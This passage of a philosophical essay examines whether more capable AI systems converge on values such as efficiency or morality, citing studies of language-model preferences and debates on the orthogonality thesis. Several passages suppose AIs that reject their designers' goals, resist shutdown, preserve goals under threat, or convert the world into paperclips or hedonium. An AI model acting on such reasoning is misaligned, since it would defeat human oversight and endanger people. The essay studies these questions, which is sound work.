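The estimated utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If a model chose at random, about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a preference cycle, but for the largest models, fewer than 1% did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

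More capable models also had more similar utilities. But they showed no stronger preference than weaker models for outcomes that give an AI non-coercive power, and they showed a stronger preference against coercive power. Power is not the same as efficiency, but if capability led models to value things useful for many goals for their own sake, we might expect more capable models to have a stronger preference for power.

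Other researchers doubt that such choices reveal stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate if the model can answer that it is indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions and varied details such as whether the options were in ascending or descending order. These trivial changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people of different countries.

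Another problem is that a model may have several rankings instead of one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair of items in sets of 50. If a model with a single ranking and some random noise picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B preferred hitting a male athlete to hitting a male executive, and hitting the executive to hitting an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

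A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. A version of DeepSeek-R1 seemed to use nearly five in the car dilemmas, while Google's Gemma 4 seemed to use one. This partly supports Heylighen, who expects language models to have many values that do not reduce to a single utility function. The DeepSeek model also seemed to use about four rankings when asked a factual question, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Its beliefs were therefore almost as inconsistent as its values, as one might expect if both came from the same learned associations. But Chawla and colleagues caution that their rankings describe behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

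Even a consistent preference may not function as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated utilities for seven models and used them to predict held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Work for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

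The models could do better work, since prompts that stressed the importance of performing well gave a win rate of 76.8%. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed, but an agent that wanted the outcome should have tried harder if it saw any chance of getting it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games, where models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than their answers to direct questions suggested. A model that says it prefers saving electricity may therefore do nothing to save it.

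### Whether shared data explains the similarity

Both *Utility Engineering* and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) provide evidence that different models express similar values. *Knowing But Not Doing* gave ten leading models 3,000 dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the values that any two of them chose. The values that models reported in a questionnaire predicted their own decisions much less well, with an average correlation of 0.32. We would expect agreement between models if intelligence itself pushed minds towards certain values, but the models also learned from much of the same writing, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is the main cause.

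What the models converge on favours the second explanation. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models with people who had answered questions about whom a self-driving car should save. The distance between a model's preferences and the human average was roughly proportional to

(number of parameters)^(−0.10).

A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer to the human average, and one with a thousand times as many was about 50% closer. Larger models may be closer because they reproduce the patterns in human writing more accurately. That would be less surprising than intelligence alone leading every mind to the average opinion of people who took a survey about car crashes. Takemoto leaves open whether the larger models share a value system or are simply more consistent.

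Developers also train models to give answers that people like, which could make the models more alike whatever their original training data. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examined this possibility for the content of models' writing, though not for their values. Given suitable prompts, models already produced similar outputs before this later training. Models trained on deliberately implausible metaphors failed to learn them and reinforced only patterns they already had. This suggests that the original training data is a source of the similarity.

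A better test would be to train equally capable models on very different data and compare what they valued. In existing models, size, data and later training tend to increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. It would also be hard to identify the cause if every future language model expressed a love of efficiency, because they might only have learned it from the many people who have written in praise of thrift and saving time.

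## Whether understanding morality would change a system's goals

Morality is a much older candidate than efficiency for a goal that every intelligent being must share. The argument rests on three claims: that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover them, and that anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. If all three were true, an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would eventually give up that goal through reasoning, and the orthogonality thesis would be false.

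The first claim is moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. The third is a version of moral internalism, the view that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something have a motive to do it. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe they ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to give. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

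### Who accepts the three claims

Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge, so nobody does wrong knowingly. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, list several later philosophers with related views. Kant based moral agency on reason, Thomas Nagel held that moral reasons motivate any rational agent, and Alan Gewirth argued that agents must respect one another's rights to be logically consistent. Hume denied that beliefs alone can motivate. Armstrong questioned whether any improvement in a chess computer would lead it to start feeding the hungry.

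In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists, according to Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

Many people who have never heard of metaethics seem to expect intelligent machines to be moral. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In two of them, people rated an AI, read about a breakthrough that rapidly made it more intelligent, and then rated it as more moral than before. This is a reason to be wary of the argument's intuitive appeal, though it doesn't show that the participants were wrong.

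It is also unclear how a machine would discover moral truths. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that "the pain-pleasure axis discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". If he is right, an AI that could examine its own pain and pleasure would learn what matters. But a machine without feelings could not do this, and a machine that felt pain might conclude that its own pain was bad without caring about anyone else's.

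Other realists compare morality with mathematics. An AI clever enough to take over the world would know many truths that no instrument can detect, such as theorems about prime numbers, so perhaps it would also know moral truths. However, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would have a reason to correct its mathematical errors, because they would reduce its output, but it might never notice that it was wrong about the ethics of making paperclips.

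Further thought could even lead an AI away from human values. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have little reason to trust our moral beliefs, because natural selection gave us whichever ones helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that these arguments support drastic changes to human values and might lead an AI to become unaligned.

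### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung mainly disputes the claim that knowing what is moral would motivate a system to do it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human, but if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no reason to do what the papers recommended.

Philosophers have long discussed human "amoralists", who can give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists say that amoralists don't sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and may use "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong". Dung applies this to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine's statement was not a genuine moral judgement, but it doesn't rule out such a machine, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

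In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky describes a stronger view, "universalist moral internalism", on which what is right must by definition motivate everyone who understands it. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Its defenders could insist that a paperclip maximiser doesn't truly understand rightness, but the machine might still predict with extreme accuracy what people would say about right and wrong. Yudkowsky thinks most modern internalists hold only that people who call something right are partly claiming that it motivates them.

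Even if moral knowledge always produced a motive, the motive might be too weak to change what a system does. Suppose the pi calculator has promised to return a borrowed computer tonight, but could produce another million digits by keeping it. If recognising that it ought to return the computer motivates it only as much as the prospect of 1,000 more digits would, it has the motive internalists describe but still keeps the computer. Dung notes that on many internalist views, other desires can defeat moral motives. On some, the motives arise only in agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

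Moral knowledge could also change what an AI does even if internalism is false. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that an AI could commit itself to acting on its moral judgements even if those judgements had no motivating force of their own. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s, when slavery is widely accepted. If people give it the goal of following their values, it will permit slavery. But if its goal is to do what is right, and it can investigate what that is, it may come to oppose slavery.

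Its final goal would not have changed, though. The goal would have been to do right all along, and the system would have learned what that involves, just as the pi calculator's goal is to find the trillionth digit before it knows what the digit is. The pi calculator could make the same discovery about slavery and keep calculating pi.

### Pain on a Tuesday

Bostrom answers the moral argument by separating intelligence from rationality, using Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a mild one on a Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. He has made no factual mistake, so Parfit concludes that the preference itself is irrational.

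The man is an imperfect planner, because when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He would then pay to postpone the operation until the following Tuesday, and do the same a week later, so a hospital that charged for rescheduling could keep collecting fees from him. But a machine could have a more stable version of the preference. Suppose a pi calculator never gives any value, even on Tuesdays, to digits it produces on Tuesdays. It would schedule its repairs for Tuesdays, work hard for the rest of the week, and have no reason to change this schedule when Tuesday came.

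Some realists think that a much more intelligent machine would recognize that the day of the week makes no difference. But the pi calculator could already have every fact about Tuesdays, and it would not learn from better prediction and planning that digits calculated on Tuesdays are worth having. To recognize that, it might need what Bostrom describes as a sensitivity to "objective reason". Full rationality may require this sensitivity, but intelligence in his sense does not, so a machine without it could still be extremely powerful.

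### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

One could object that Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" is too narrow. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) treats intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. It suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. An AI with this ability could question the goals its designers gave it, and perhaps refuse them. But the paper discusses what kind of AI people should want, and does not predict that every powerful AI will have this ability.

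Yudkowsky replies that thick definitions of intelligence don't affect what a machine can do. A paperclip maximiser that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, is just as powerful even if philosophers refuse to call it intelligent.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for thinking AI could wipe out humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if the first is about general intelligence, which is like a human's but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

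Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. Go programs resemble the soldier. They play better than any human but threaten nobody, because they can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of all this would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. This limit on its thinking looks arbitrary to them.

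A general can reconsider which battles to fight without reconsidering whether the war is worth winning, so the comparison with her supports their argument less than it seems to. A Go program could take an equally wide view of the world and still treat everything in it as a means to winning games.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways of repairing the case for existential risk. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They think that someone who said this could call human extinction bad only by their own standards, and could not discuss the matter with a person who had different ones. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts moral realism yet discusses ethics almost daily. The second is to say that the machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon question whether moral insight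 without motivation is possible, while Dung argues that it is. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage.

### Häggström's answer

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might fail to act on reflection about its goals. Häggström takes them in turn:

1. It might be unable to reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do any kind of thinking that humans can.
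2. It might be able to reflect on them but never do so. He expects that it sometimes would, though how often may depend on its design.
3. It might reflect on its goals but never revise them. He thinks this is nearly right, and that exceptions would be rare.
4. It might revise its goals and then not act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because an AI's goals are, by definition, what it acts to achieve.

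His case therefore depends mainly on the third. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems, it will judge the change by its present goal, as Gandhi did with the pill, and so will usually keep it. Häggström's exceptions are cases like the promise to Alice, in which changing the goal serves the original goal. In one, the paperclip maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead because a more powerful AI threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it makes the change.

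The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't rise above its narrow view and recognise a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips would never have been its real goal. It would have wanted to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is impossible if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true.

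Häggström's reply to the charge of arbitrariness is more convincing. He distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing so. Müller and Cannon think a Go machine should be able to realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if utility means the number of games the machine wins, the statement is false, because the deaths would have a utility of exactly zero. If negative utility instead meant breaking more of the Ten Commandments, the machine would agree that the statement was true but see no reason to care.

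*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the mechanism behind Häggström's third answer. In one of its examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. The paper argues that she has not been instrumentally irrational, because she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic used a simplified version of another example, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue but will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she fails to take a necessary step towards something she still wants.

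The critic seems right about agents that judge the future by their present goals. The paper's conclusion is also too weak to support the moral argument. It implies at most that a paperclip maximiser could drop its goal without being irrational, which gives the maximiser no more reason to adopt moral goals than to start collecting stamps.

### Whether training would produce moral motives

Bostrom suggests that a strong enough standing desire could override any moral belief. One objection is that today's AIs end up with whatever motives their training produces, because developers don't write desires into them directly. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they ended up able to reason about ethics and criticise some of their own instincts. Training an AI to reason well about everything might likewise produce a system that questions the goal its makers intended.

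The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, speaking to Blackman in *Existentialist Risk*, argue that a general AI's intellectual capacities would include the freedom to reject the values people gave it. This is a good reason to doubt that a trained AI will keep to its intended goal, but the goal that replaces it need not be a moral one, because the AI would presumably be as free to reject good values as bad ones.

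Dung thinks current training methods support the orthogonality thesis. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by going in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether rewards this simple could also teach a machine to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems. If they couldn't, there would be limits on the goals a machine with those abilities could have.

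Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without seriously damaging its other abilities. But to limit an AI's goals, the hypothesis would have to cover moral motives as well as moral understanding, because a machine could use an accurate understanding of ethics to manipulate people.

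The behaviour of existing language models doesn't settle whether understanding morality would change a system's goals. Thorstad asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving the correct moral reasons. Thorstad uses this example to question the assumption that a superintelligence would have only a primitive grasp of morality. But Myers and Everett attribute the moral behaviour of capable models largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it don't behave the same way.

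In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) thinks AIs might come to share human values by discovering the same moral truths. She expects this to fail if people control AIs by force, because autonomous agents won't willingly keep norms that others use to suppress them. If she is right, resentment or a desire for independence can override moral motives, and discovering moral truths is not enough to make an AI good.

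### Morality compared with efficiency

An agent with limited resources usually has a reason to use them well, even if it is alone in the universe. The pi calculator, for example, can compute another 2.5 million digits with each kilowatt-hour it saves. Its instrumental reasons to behave morally, however, depend on other agents. Suppose it could gain 10 million digits by cheating its electricity supplier, but would lose 100 million if the supplier found out and cut it off. It should deal honestly if the chance of discovery is more than one in ten. If it then built its own power station, it would no longer have this reason to be honest, but it would still have a reason to save electricity.

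Morality has a stronger case than efficiency for being wanted for its own sake. If universalist moral internalism were true, understanding what is right would be enough to make any agent want to do it. No similar argument exists for efficiency, and few people would say that wasting electricity is bad even when nobody could ever have used it.

An AI that took up morality would probably still value efficiency only as a means. Häggström discusses what would follow if pleasure were the only good thing. A superintelligence moved by this truth would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. This is a measure of efficiency, but the AI would care about it because it wanted pleasure and had a limited amount of matter. Human brains would score badly, so it would also have a reason to replace them.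 (Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way.)

Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. For efficiency, one would have to show that a machine with limited resources could plan well only if it would also make sacrifices for savings it had no use for. The pi calculator looks like a counterexample, since it can work out what a saving is worth and ignore savings that are worth nothing to it.

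For morality, Railton's hypothesis could meet Dung's requirement if learning to solve hard problems always produced moral motives. Otherwise, the argument needs all three of its original claims, and moral motives would also have to be strong enough to outweigh any other desire. If they were weaker, the pi calculator could know that it ought to return the borrowed computer and still keep it to calculate an extra million digits.
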